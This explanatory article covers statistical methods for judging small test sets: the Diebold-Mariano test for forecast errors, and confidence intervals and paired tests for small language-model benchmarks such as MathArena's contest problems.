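Suppose a forecaster has six one-month-ahead errors from each of two methods. The numbers are made up.

| Month | Error of A | Error of B | A² − B² |
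|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | −5 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | −7 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | −8 |
| 6 | −3 | −4 | −7 |

The mean squared error is 4.67 for A and 8.67 for B, so A's is 46% lower. The standard way to judge such a gap is the Diebold-Mariano test, which the economists Diebold and Mariano published in 1995. It works on the differences in the last column, $d_t$, and the null hypothesis is that their true mean is zero. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, set out the test together with the correction that Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed in 1997. With $n$ errors at a horizon of $h$ periods, the two statistics are:

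$$DM = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{\bar d}{\hat\omega} \qquad\qquad DM^{*} = \sqrt{n+1-2h+\frac{h(h-1)}{n}}\;\frac{\bar d}{\hat\omega}$$

$$\hat\omega^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j \qquad\qquad \hat\gamma_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=j+1}^{n}(d_t-\bar d)(d_{t-j}-\bar d)$$

Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences and $\hat\gamma_j$ is the covariance between differences $j$ periods apart. The sum allows for the overlap between forecasts made more than one period ahead. The correction shrinks the statistic and uses a $t$ distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom instead of the normal distribution.

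In the example the mean difference $\bar d$ is −4. The deviations from it are −1, 4, −3, 7, −4 and −3, and their squares add up to 100, so $\hat\gamma_0$ is 16.67. For forecasts one month ahead there are no covariances to add, so $\hat\omega$ is 4.08. The original statistic is $\sqrt{6} \times (-4/4.08) = -2.40$, which is beyond the usual threshold of 1.96 and has a p-value of 0.016. The corrected statistic is $\sqrt{5} \times (-4/4.08) = -2.19$, which is within the threshold of 2.57 for five degrees of freedom and has a p-value of 0.08.

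So the original test identifies A as the better method, but the corrected test does not. The corrected test is the more trustworthy one here because, in simulations by Harvey and colleagues with as few as eight errors, it gave false positives at close to the intended rate for one-step forecasts. A report could simply give the 95% interval for the difference in mean squared error, which runs from −8.7 to 0.7.

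If the same 12 errors came from forecasts made two months ahead, the formula would also include $\hat\gamma_1$. The products of neighbouring deviations add up to −53, so $\hat\omega^2$ would be (100 − 106)/6, which is −1. A variance can't be negative, so the statistic would be undefined.

Negative variance estimates are common in short tests. In simulations of forecasts six periods ahead, Harvey and colleagues got one about 20% of the time from 16 errors and more than 40% of the time from eight. Diebold and Mariano had expected this to be rare and suggested treating a negative variance as zero, which automatically counts as a significant difference. In the simulations, that advice raised the false-positive rate of a 10% test to almost 50% in the worst cases. For forecasts more than one period ahead, Harvey and colleagues recommend a version by Coroneo and Iacone whose variance estimate is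 always positive. That test is demanding on tiny samples, because six errors leave two degrees of freedom and the statistic then has to exceed 4.30.

### How much test data an improvement needs

Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, examined how long a test period must be for a given reduction in mean squared error to be significant at the 5% level. *Finite Sample Weighting of Recursive Forecast Errors* (Brooks, Burke and Stanescu, 2016) summarizes the answer as typically more than 100 observations, and adds that studies using monthly or quarterly data often have fewer.

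In the simplest case, all the errors are normal and independent, including between the two models. If the models are equally accurate, the ratio of their mean squared errors then follows an $F$ distribution. The table gives the observed reduction in mean squared error needed for significance in a one-sided 5% test.

| Test errors per model | Reduction in mean squared error needed |
|---|---|
| 6 | 77% |
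| 12 | 63% |
| 24 | 50% |
| 50 | 38% |
| 100 | 28% |
| 200 | 21% |

An observed 20% reduction needs about 220 test errors to be significant. If the true reduction is 20%, a forecaster with 220 test errors will see a significant result only about half the time, and would need around 500 to see one 80% of the time.

Real comparisons are usually easier than this, because the same shocks affect both models. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9 and the forecaster analyses the differences, the number of one-step errors needed falls from 220 to about 40, which is still more than three years of monthly testing.

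Each observation kept for the test period leaves one fewer for the first fit. Brooks and colleagues complain that most researchers choose the split without giving a reason, and that they commonly use two thirds or more of the data for the first fit. They propose starting to forecast as early as possible and giving less weight to the early, less certain forecasts. One of their schemes weights each squared error by the inverse of the forecast's variance.

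The weight given to an early forecast depends on the model. If the forecast is just the average of $t$ past values, its error variance is $\sigma^2(1+1/t)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the observations. This is $1.25\sigma^2$ after four observations and $1.03\sigma^2$ after 36, so the early forecast, which a standard holdout would discard, gets 82% as much weight as the later one. A straight-line trend is harder to estimate, so the early forecast would get only about 45% as much weight. In simulations with small samples, the weighting picked the correct model considerably more often than the standard approach. Brooks and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof their weights are the best ones, and the variance formula assumes that the model is correct from the start of the series.

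Inoue and Kilian propose a more radical response, which is to skip the holdout and test on the full sample. Researchers often find that a variable predicts well within the sample but fails in the holdout. The holdout may have been too short to detect a real effect, though researchers usually conclude that the first result was a fluke. A failed short test should therefore count only as weak evidence against the variable. But the case for full-sample tests is weaker when the series is short and the model is wrong, which is often the case when the test period is short.

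The forecaster should fix the cut-off date before seeing the results. Someone who tries several dates and reports the most favourable one will find "significant" improvements far too often. Hansen and Timmermann developed adjusted p-values for this situation, which Brooks and colleagues also describe.

### Pooling many short series

The other way to get more test errors is to use more series, as the M competitions do. Organisers give entrants a large collection of series, hold back the end of each one, and rank methods by average accuracy. M4, in 2018, had 100,000 series.

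The average describes how a method does on a typical series from the collection. Suppose method A beats method B on 550 of 1,000 series. If the series are independent, the 95% interval for that share is 52% to 58%, so A is almost certainly the better choice for the collection. For someone with one series from that collection, A is still the sensible first guess, but B would have been better 45% of the time. Another 100,000 series would narrow the interval but not improve those odds, which would require more data on the series itself or on series known to behave like it.

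The result also depends on which series are in the collection. Cerqueira and colleagues recall a comparison on 1,045 monthly series, averaging 118 observations each, in which machine-learning methods did worse than traditional ones such as ARIMA and exponential smoothing. Later work by the same group found that this held only for short series, and a machine-learning method later won M5, the next competition. A forecaster with ten years of monthly data should probably give more weight to the earlier result, because its series were about that long.

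A collection of series may hold far fewer independent observations than it has series. In M5, entrants forecast 42,840 series of Walmart sales over the same 28 days. As with the Greek fish catches, a single shock can affect many of them at once. Suppose A's advantage over B has a correlation of 0.01 between any two series. The variance of the average advantage is then 429 times what it would be if the series were independent, so the average is only about as precise as one from 100 independent series. Testing over several separate periods would help more than adding another 10,000 products.

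The M5 organisers published 95% intervals around the methods' average ranks, so readers can see which adjacent methods are too close to separate. But the calculation treats the series as independent, so the intervals probably understate how much the ranks could change in another month. The M4 organisers asked entrants for 95% prediction intervals, but those don't measure uncertainty about the ranking.

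The 2021 experiment with 50 models is a benchmark of this kind, and its tables give the spread of losses across series but no interval for the average. Readers can calculate intervals for the shares in the second column of the table above. Blocked cross-validation found the best model in 10% of 3,111 series and a single holdout in 7%. The half-width is about 1 percentage point, so the difference is probably real. Among the 371 shorter series, shuffled cross-validation found the best model in 8% and a single holdout in 6%. The half-width there is nearly 3 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

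Benchmarks built from a handful of datasets have little to average over, and their creators choose which datasets to include. In a study of that choice's effect, using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong algorithm as the best by about 40%.

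## An accuracy figure from twenty questions

Unlike forecast errors, pass rates come with a ready-made formula for the standard error, but it can fail on small sets, as a test from LangChain shows. (LangChain makes software for building applications on language models.)

This test has 20 questions, in which a model has to spell out strings of letters by calling tools, one for each of the 26 letters of the alphabet. Bowyer and colleagues used public results for several models, including versions of GPT-4 and Llama 2, to calculate 95% intervals for their pass rates. With the simplest rule, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, some intervals ran outside the range from 0 to 100% and others had zero width.

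Both faults are easy to reproduce with 20 items. The upper limit is 100.6% for 17 passes and 104.6% for 19. For 20 passes, the estimated standard error is $\sqrt{1 \times 0/20} = 0$, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Taken literally, 20 correct answers would prove that the model never fails. The larger $t$ multiplier that suits a handful of forecast errors doesn't help here, because the standard error it multiplies is zero.

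### Five rules for one pass rate

Write $S$ for the number of passes, $n$ for the number of items, $\hat p = S/n$ for the observed pass rate and $p$ for the true one. The simplest rule is the normal-approximation interval, also known as the Wald or CLT interval (after the central limit theorem):

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

This rule makes two approximations. It treats the scatter of the scores as a normal distribution, and it calculates the standard error from the observed rate instead of the true one. The second approximation shrinks the interval to zero width at 20 out of 20.

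The Wilson interval keeps the first approximation and drops the second. It contains every candidate rate $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score, where each candidate supplies its own standard error:

$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in $p$, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

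For 20 out of 20, the condition reduces to $1-p \le 3.84\,p/20$, so $p$ must be at least 20/23.84, or 83.9%. The midpoint of a Wilson interval is the pass rate after adding about two imaginary passes and two imaginary failures. Adding them moves the interval towards 50%, and the interval stays between 0 and 100%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval drops both approximations and uses the exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit $p_L$ is the rate at which a score of $S$ or more would happen 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which a score of $S$ or less would happen 2.5% of the time:

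$$\sum_{k=S}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^{\,k}(1-p_L)^{n-k} = 0.025 \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{S}\binom{n}{k}p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{n-k} = 0.025$$

For 20 out of 20, the lower limit solves $p_L^{20} = 0.025$, which gives 83.2%. The upper limit is 100%.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the evaluator believed about the true rate before the test. If the prior is uniform, meaning every rate is equally likely, the distribution after 16 passes and 4 failures is Beta(17, 5), with density proportional to $p^{16}(1-p)^4$. Cutting off 2.5% at each end leaves the 95% interval. Given that prior, the true rate has a 95% chance of lying inside this interval. The Jeffreys interval works the same way, but its prior adds half an imaginary pass and half an imaginary failure to the results, while the uniform prior adds one of each.

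| Rule | 16 of 20 (80%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 62.5 to 97.5% | 100 to 100% |
| Wilson | 58.4 to 91.9% | 83.9 to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 56.3 to 94.3% | 83.2 to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 58.1 to 91.8% | 83.9 to 99.9% |
| Jeffreys | 59.2 to 92.8% | 88.3 to 100% |

For a perfect score, the Jeffreys upper limit is set to 100% by convention. The uniform-prior interval for 20 out of 20 excludes 100%, which is odd for a model that made no mistakes. Taking the whole excluded 5% from the lower end fixes this and gives an interval of 86.7% to 100%.

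For 16 correct answers out of 20, the normal interval excludes a true rate of 60%, while all the other intervals include it. Including it is correct, because a model with a true rate of 60% scores 16 or more about 5% of the time.

All five rules treat the items as independent, an assumption that fails when several questions share a text or a code repository.

### How often each interval contains the true rate

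For a fixed number of items, a rule's exact coverage is the sum of the probabilities of all the scores whose intervals contain the true rate. This table gives the coverage for 20 items at four true rates. The uniform-prior Bayesian interval has the same coverage as Wilson's at all four.

| True rate | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 80% | 92% | 96% | 98% |
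| 90% | 88% | 96% | 99% |
| 95% | 64% | 92% | 98% |

The normal interval is fine for a model that passes half the items but very poor for one that passes nearly all of them. A model with a true pass rate of 95% scores 20 out of 20 about 36% of the time, and the interval then has zero width and misses the true rate.

Bowyer and colleagues used simulation to measure coverage, which is how often an interval contains the true rate. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 100% and generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), 80,000 in all. Averaged over the true rates, the 95% normal intervals had only 92.5% coverage at 100 items. If normal intervals worked as intended, a multiplier of 1.78 instead of 1.96 would give that coverage.

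Perfect and zero scores account for most of the shortfall in coverage, because the normal interval has no width at either score. When true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every score from 0 to $n$ is equally likely. Those two scores are therefore 2 of the 101 equally likely scores on 100 items and 2 of the 4 on three items, so on three items the normal interval can cover the true rate at most half the time.

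The bootstrap also failed. This popular method draws new datasets at random from the observed results, with repeats allowed, and takes the interval from the spread of their averages. Bowyer and colleagues drew 10,000 datasets for each interval. But if the model passed all 20 items, there are no failures to draw, so every new dataset also has 20 passes and the interval again shrinks to a point.

Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to 95% coverage at every size. This was guaranteed for the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, because its average coverage is exactly 95% when the true rates are uniform. The results are stronger evidence for it when the researchers drew the rates from other distributions. With rates clustered around 83%, for instance, the intervals were somewhat too wide at small sizes, but the problem faded quickly as items were added.

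Statisticians have known about the normal interval's faults for much longer. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that its coverage is both low and erratic. When the true rate is 50%, for example, the interval contains it 95% of the time with 17 items but only 92% with 40. They recommended the Wilson or the Jeffreys interval for sets of up to 40 items.

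A newer set of simulations supports much the same conclusion. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, presents evalstats, a free software package, and tests the methods it might use. For pass/fail items, the simulations used 12 true rates from 2% to 98% and repeated each case 2,000 times.

| Rule | Coverage, 15 items | Coverage, all sizes | Worst case | Average width |
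|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 69% | 83% | 17% | 18 points |
| Bootstrap | 69% | 83% | 17% | 18 points |
| Wilson | 96% | 95% | 91% | 21 points |
| Jeffreys | 96% | 96% | 89% | 20 points |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 97% | 95% | 81% | 21 points |
| Clopper-Pearson | 99% | 98% | 95% | 23 points |

The normal interval looks worse in these results than in those of Bowyer and colleagues, mainly because more of the simulated models had true rates close to 0 or 100%. A model with a true rate of 98% gets ten out of ten 82% of the time, so on ten items the normal interval misses that model's true rate at least that often. On small samples from real benchmark results, where pass rates were less extreme, the normal interval's coverage was 85% with 15 items and 95% with 100.

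Arawjo chose Wilson over Jeffreys as the default for pass rates only to keep the package's methods frequentist, although Jeffreys did slightly better on a score that combines width and coverage. Arawjo also says researchers should not use the bootstrap for intervals on fewer than 100 items.

Clopper-Pearson is the only rule in the table whose coverage never falls below 95%. This guarantee makes its intervals about 2 points wider on average. The extra width may be worth accepting in a safety test where the evaluator has seen no failures and needs a firm limit on how common they could be.

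The evalstats package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo says the simulations loosely informed this cutoff. In them, it was hardest at 15 items to control false positives without losing the ability to detect real differences. The cutoff also draws on other researchers' findings about correcting the scores of AI judges, which is a different problem. Neither is a strong reason not to report a Wilson interval for a ten-item test. For a score of 8 out of 10, that interval runs from 49% to 94%, which shows readers how little ten items can establish in a way that 80% alone does not.

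### Priors, and whether the normal rule is good enough

With only 20 items, a Bayesian interval can depend on the evaluator's prior, and some readers will object to this. If an evaluator's earlier experience was worth ten passes and ten failures, adding those to a score of 16 out of 20 gives an estimated true rate of 26/40, or 65%. A uniform prior gives 77%.

Bowyer and colleagues answer that they use a uniform prior so that the benchmark results determine the interval. They accept that an informative prior could give a narrower interval, but only if the information is right, and evaluators rarely have such information. In their tests with mismatched priors, the Bayesian intervals generally covered the true rate at least as well as the normal ones. The choice between standard priors matters little here. Replacing the uniform prior with the Jeffreys prior moves each limit for 16 out of 20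 by about 1 point.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal rule works well enough when its assumptions hold, but they argue that the alternatives are as easy to use, do no worse on large sets and do much better on small ones. SciPy, a free Python library, calculates Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals with a line or two of code, and even the slowest Bayesian method in their comparison took about 200 milliseconds.

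They also doubt that anyone can say how many items make the normal rule safe, and they worded their paper's title ("fewer than a few hundred") to avoid implying an exact threshold. Two examples support them. For 800 passes out of 1,000, the normal interval is 77.5 to 82.5% and the Wilson interval is 77.4 to 82.4%, so the choice makes no practical difference. For 999 passes out of 1,000, the normal interval is 99.7 to 100.1%, which goes above the possible maximum, while the Wilson interval is 99.4% to just under 100%. The number of items matters less than the number of results in the rarer category, because a test with one failure gives very little information about how often failures happen.

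### Two models on the same items

Developers often care more about which of two models is better than about one model's pass rate. Suppose models A and B each attempt the same 50 items once.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 24 | 10 |
| **A fails** | 4 | 12 |

Model A passes 34 of 50 items (68%) and model B passes 28 (56%). Both models got the same result on 36 items, so all the evidence about which is better comes from the other 14, known as discordant pairs. A passed ten of these and B passed the other four.

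If the models were equally good, each discordant item would be equally likely to go to A or B, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 14 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 4:

$$p = 2 \times \frac{1001 + 364 + 91 + 14 + 1}{2^{14}} = 0.18$$

So a 12-point lead on 50 items could easily be due to chance. With 14 discordant items, A would have to win at least 12 for the p-value to fall below 0.05. With only five, no result can be significant, because even five wins out of five gives a p-value of 0.06. A significant result requires at least six discordant items, all won by the same model if there are only six, so a lead on a 20-item set must be at least 30 points.

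The exact McNemar test is conservative on small sets. In Arawjo's simulations, it gave false positives only about 1% of the time at the 5% significance level. The evalstats package uses the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives a p-value of 0.12 in this example. In the simulations, the mid-p version detected real differences 33% of the time, versus 28% for the exact test. Its false-positive rate averaged 2% but reached 8% in the worst case.

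A p-value doesn't show how large the difference might be, so a report should include an interval too. If A alone passes $b$ items and B alone passes $c$, the standard error of the difference is:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}$$

The standard error of the difference is 7.3 points here, and the normal interval for A's lead runs from −2 to 26 points. Treating the two scores as coming from different sets of items would give −7 to 31. The paired interval is narrower because items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and this shared variation cancels out in the difference.

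For paired results on small sets, the package uses an interval by Bonett and Price. This method adds one imaginary item that only A passes and one that only B passes, then applies the normal formula to the enlarged set. For the example, this gives an interval of −3 to 26 points.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method instead. It works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 random combinations of a true rate for A, a true rate for B and a correlation between their results. The two rates are uniform, and the correlation is usually positive.
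2. For each combination, work out the probability of each cell in the two-by-two table above.
3. Weight the combination by how probable it makes the observed counts.
4. Draw again from the 10,000 according to these weights, and take the middle 95% of the differences between the two rates.

The method also gives the probability that A is better than B, which a p-value does not. A simpler calculation of the same kind uses only the 14 discordant items, of which A won ten and lost four. If we assume beforehand that A's long-run share of wins on such items is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, these results give a 94% chance that it is above half. That sounds more decisive than a p-value of 0.18, but both come from the same 14 items. The 94% also depends on the prior, which treats huge differences between the models as just as likely as small ones.

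In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the paired Bayesian interval had much better coverage on small sets than any non-Bayesian method they tried. They did not include the Bonett-Price interval. Arawjo found that its worst-case coverage was 92%, compared with 89% for the Bayesian interval, and that it took about one-eightieth of the computing time.

Arawjo's more serious objection is that the Bayesian method gets worse as the number of items grows. In the simulations, a nominal 5% test for paired results based on this method gave false positives 2% of the time with 20 items, 4% with 50 and 9% with 100. More data should not make a sound method worse, so the fault probably lies in the computation. With more items, fewer of the 10,000 random combinations fit the results, so the interval depends on a small number of them. If this is the cause, drawing more combinations would help. The objection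 matters little for sets of 50 items or fewer, but the Bonett-Price interval is simpler and works at least as well, so it is easier to recommend.

### How large a difference a small set can detect

An evaluator can estimate before a test whether it is large enough. Let $\delta$ be the true difference between two models' pass rates and $d$ the share of items on which their results differ. The power of a test is its chance of finding a significant difference when a real one exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which leads to:

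$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

If the two models' results differ on 30% of the items, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 230 items.

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, studied a less demanding goal, ranking two models in the same order as the full benchmark. Developers save time and money by running models on only a small part of a benchmark. For each subset size, the researchers looked for the smallest difference in full-benchmark accuracy at which the subset ranked the two models correctly at least 80% of the time.

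Their largest collection of results covered 447 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The smallest detectable difference was 6.6 points (95% confidence interval ±0.9) with 50 randomly chosen questions and 4.4 points (±0.6) with 100.

"Detectable" here doesn't mean statistically significant. A developer who trusts a ranking that is right 80% of the time will still pick the worse model one time in five, compared with half the time for a coin toss. The next table shows the percentage-point difference each standard requires for two models whose results differ on 30% of items.

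| Items | Right order 80% of the time | Significant 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 | 20 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 15 |
| 500 | 2.1 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 5 |

The middle column nearly matches what Yauney and colleagues measured at 50 and 100 questions. The right-hand column, which shows the differences a significance test can find, is about three times as large, so treating their measurements as those differences would be a serious mistake.

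Twenty items are too few to meet the second standard, whatever the difference between the models. If two models disagree on 30% of items, a 20-item test will include six or more such items only 58% of the time, so the exact McNemar test would fall well short of 80% power even if the same model were right on all of them.

Choosing the questions carefully helps on the smallest subsets. A method called Anchor Points groups questions that earlier models answered similarly and picks one from each group. It reduced the detectable difference to 4.1 points with 50 questions and 3.7 with 100. But in this comparison it relied on the results of 300 earlier models on the full benchmark, which the maker of a new 20-question test won't have. With about 250 questions, choosing at random did about as well as any other method and could rank models 2 points apart. That is better than the formula predicts,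 perhaps because models with similar scores also tend to fail the same questions.

Small subsets work best when the models' scores are far apart, but developers usually compare models with similar scores. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 models with 8 billion parameters each and found that 51% of the pairs differed by 5 points or less on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, no method could reliably rank those pairs.

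### Picking the best of several

Suppose a developer tests eight models on 30 items and keeps the one with the highest score. Unknown to the developer, all eight have a true pass rate of 70%. On average, the highest-scoring model will pass 24.4 of the 30 items, or about 81%, so the developer will expect it to do about 11 percentage points better in use than it will.

This calculation treats the eight scores as independent. When the models answer the same questions, part of the luck affects all their scores alike and doesn't create differences between them. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the highest score averages about 78%.

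An ordinary interval around the winning score doesn't correct for the selection. If a single model has a true rate of 70%, its Wilson interval lies entirely above 70% only when it passes 26 or more of the 30 items, which happens 3% of the time. But the best of eight independent scores from such models is that high 22% of the time, so a 95% interval for the winner contains the true rate only 78% of the time.

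The more options are compared, the more the best score overstates true accuracy. Arawjo describes a typical task in which a developer chooses among eight models and five prompts using a 30-item set. If all 40 combinations had a true accuracy of 70% and their scores were independent, the best score would average 87%.

A better model also often fails to get the top score on a small set. If one of the eight models has a true rate of 80% and the other seven have 70%, the better model scores highest outright in only 39% of tests. It ties for first in another 15%, and in the rest a weaker model scores higher.

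One remedy is to widen the intervals so that all of them contain their true rates at once about 95% of the time. With $m$ intervals, the Šidák method sets the confidence level of each to $0.95^{1/m}$. For eight models this is 99.4%, and the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.73. In the example with equal models, Wilson intervals calculated this way miss the winner's true rate only about 2% of the time.

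Arawjo recommends the same correction for the differences between models. Eight models make 28 pairs, so each interval needs a multiplier of 3.12. With intervals that wide on 30 items, most of the models will be statistically tied, so the developer can choose among them on price or speed.

The other remedy is to test the winner again on new items, just as a forecaster with enough data measures the chosen model on a second holdout. Luck that helped a model on the first 30 items has no effect on the next 30, so the second score will average 70%, though its interval still has a half-width of 16 points. A developer with no more items can at least report how many models and prompts they compared, along with all the scores.

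## Repeated runs on a fixed set of contest problems

The intervals in the last section were for models that attempted each question once. Evaluators often let a model attempt every question several times and average the results, which makes it less obvious how many observations the score is based on.

MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, repeatedly tests models on problems from recent mathematics contests. The team runs the tests shortly after each contest, before developers have had time to train on the problems (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, *MathArena*, 2025). AIME and two university-run contests, HMMT and BRUMO, have only 30 problems each, and a fourth contest, CMIMC, has 40. The team also uses 20 recent problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. Each model attempts every problem four times.

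### These problems or problems like them

Suppose a model always solves 15 of 30 problems and never solves the other 15. Four attempts at each problem give 60 passes out of 120, or 50%. The standard error of that score depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is the model's expected score on exactly the items in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is its expected score on the wider population of items that the set represents.

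The standard error is zero for benchmark accuracy, because another four attempts on each problem would again give 60 passes out of 120. It is $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or about 9 percentage points, for generalized accuracy, because a different 30 problems might include 12 or 18 that the model can solve. The second, third and fourth attempts don't reduce this error, because they only repeat the result of the first.

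Treating all 120 outcomes as independent gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/120}$, or 4.6 points, which is wrong for both targets. A nominal 95% interval for generalized accuracy, computed as the score plus or minus 1.96 of these standard errors, would contain the true rate only 64% of the time.

MathArena pools answers in this way to compute its published accuracy intervals. GPT-5 solved 55% of the Project Euler problems, and Balunovic and colleagues give a half-width of 10.9 points. The normal approximation gives that half-width for 80 independent answers, but these answers came from only 20 problems.

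### Why the pooled figure falls in between

Miller's split of the variance, from the first section, shows how far off the pooled figure can be. Write $B$ for the variance between items and $W$ for the average variance between attempts at the same item. For pass/fail items the two add up to $p(1-p)$. With $n$ items and $K$ attempts at each, the squared standard errors are:

$$\text{benchmark: } \frac{W}{nK} \qquad \text{pooled: } \frac{B+W}{nK} \qquad \text{generalized: } \frac{B}{n}+\frac{W}{nK}$$

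The pooled value is never smaller than the first or larger than the last. All three are equal only if $B$ is zero, which means every problem is equally hard for the model. The table gives the standard errors for a score of 50% on 30 problems with four attempts at each.

| Share of variance between problems | Benchmark accuracy | Pooled | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 points | 4.6 points | 4.6 points |
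| One third | 3.7 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| Three quarters | 2.3 | 4.6 | 8.2 |
| All | 0 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

When the results for individual problems are missing, a reader can still use the formulas to bound the correct half-width from the pooled one. For benchmark accuracy, it lies between zero and the pooled half-width. For generalized accuracy, it lies between the pooled half-width and $\sqrt{K}$ times that, so with four attempts, doubling the published half-width makes the interval wide enough. GPT-5's 55% on Project Euler could be uncertain by as much as 22 points for new problems of that kind. Its average over the four contests, 91.25% plus or minus 2.4, could be uncertain by nearly 5 points, while the top three models were within 1 point of each other.

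With the results for each problem, which MathArena publishes, there is no need to guess. If $\hat p_i$ is the share of attempts at problem $i$ that succeeded and $\bar p$ is the average of these shares, then:

$$SE_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}{K-1}} \qquad SE_{\text{generalized}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i(\hat p_i-\bar p)^2}{n(n-1)}}$$

The generalized formula divides the standard deviation of the 30 problem averages by $\sqrt{30}$. It needs no separate term for random variation between attempts, because that variation already adds to the spread of the averages.

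In a study of repeated runs on coding problems, Zhou and colleagues found that the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should be for the given problems and about half as wide as it should be for new ones (cited in Ye, 2026, *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*). With five attempts per problem, both errors would occur if differences between problems accounted for three quarters of the variance in results.

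*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), a study of a training method, avoids the mistake. The researchers made 16 attempts at each problem, averaged them, and calculated intervals by redrawing whole problems. For a 30-problem contest, they note, this gives 30 paired observations and not 480. Pooling could have made the intervals up to four times too narrow. (They add that their intervals leave out a further source of chance, which is that training the model again from a different random start might produce a better or worse one.)

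### What more attempts can reduce

More attempts shrink only $W/(nK)$. In Miller's example from the first section, with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, a third of the variance lies between problems. With 30 problems the standard errors are:

| Attempts per problem | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 points | 9.1 points | 9.1 points |
| 4 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
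| 16 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 0 | 5.3 | 0 |

Going from four attempts to 64 takes 16 times as much compute but makes the estimate of generalized accuracy only about a sixth more precise. The pooled uncertainty figure meanwhile falls to 1.1 points, so an evaluator who pools attempts can seem to reach any precision without adding problems.

Miller advises adding attempts until $W/K$ is much smaller than $B$ and then stopping. This works when the number of problems is fixed, as it is for a contest. An evaluator who can commission new problems should also consider their price. If a new problem costs $c$ times as much as one attempt, making $\sqrt{cW/B}$ attempts at each problem gives the most precise estimate of generalized accuracy for a given budget. In the example $W/B$ is 2, so if a problem costs as much as 100 attempts, the best number of attempts per problem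 is about 14.

Evaluators can eliminate the variance between attempts on some tests. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with its first word, they can use the probability it gave to the right answer as the score instead of sampling answers. Miller recommends this where possible, but it doesn't work for contest problems, which take a long chain of reasoning.

Balunovic and colleagues checked their choice of four attempts per problem. They had each of four models produce 100 solutions to every problem, split these into 25 groups of four, and plotted the 25 scores for each model. The scores lay close together, which they took as support for averaging over four runs. This is reasonable evidence about accuracy on this benchmark, but not about how the scores would change with other problems, because all 25 scores came from the same ones.

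Four attempts may also be too few to settle a ranking, even on the given problems. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) ran 11 models up to 80 times on each of four 30-problem contest sets. They measured how many runs it took for the ranking by average score to match the ranking after all 80 runs and stay that way. This took an average of about 27 runs for BRUMO and 44 for HMMT. The test is strict, since a single swap between two nearly equal models counts as a failure.

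### Holding the problems fixed

The case for benchmark accuracy starts from human contests. Balunovic and colleagues point out that organisers routinely use small contests to rank people. A medal is awarded for performance on that day's problems, so it has no error bar to account for problems that could have been set instead. A comparison between a model and contestants who were given the same problems can be read the same way. On HMMT, the top 1% of human participants averaged 66.8%, and GPT-5 scored 88.3%.

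Ye gives other uses for this target, including reporting a score on a published benchmark, auditing a fixed bank of questions and comparing two models on the same problems. Repeating the evaluation would use the same problems, so differences in their difficulty are not sampling noise. Ye uses the same extreme case, with half the problems always solved and half never solved, to show that an interval designed for randomly drawn problems can indicate uncertainty where there is none.

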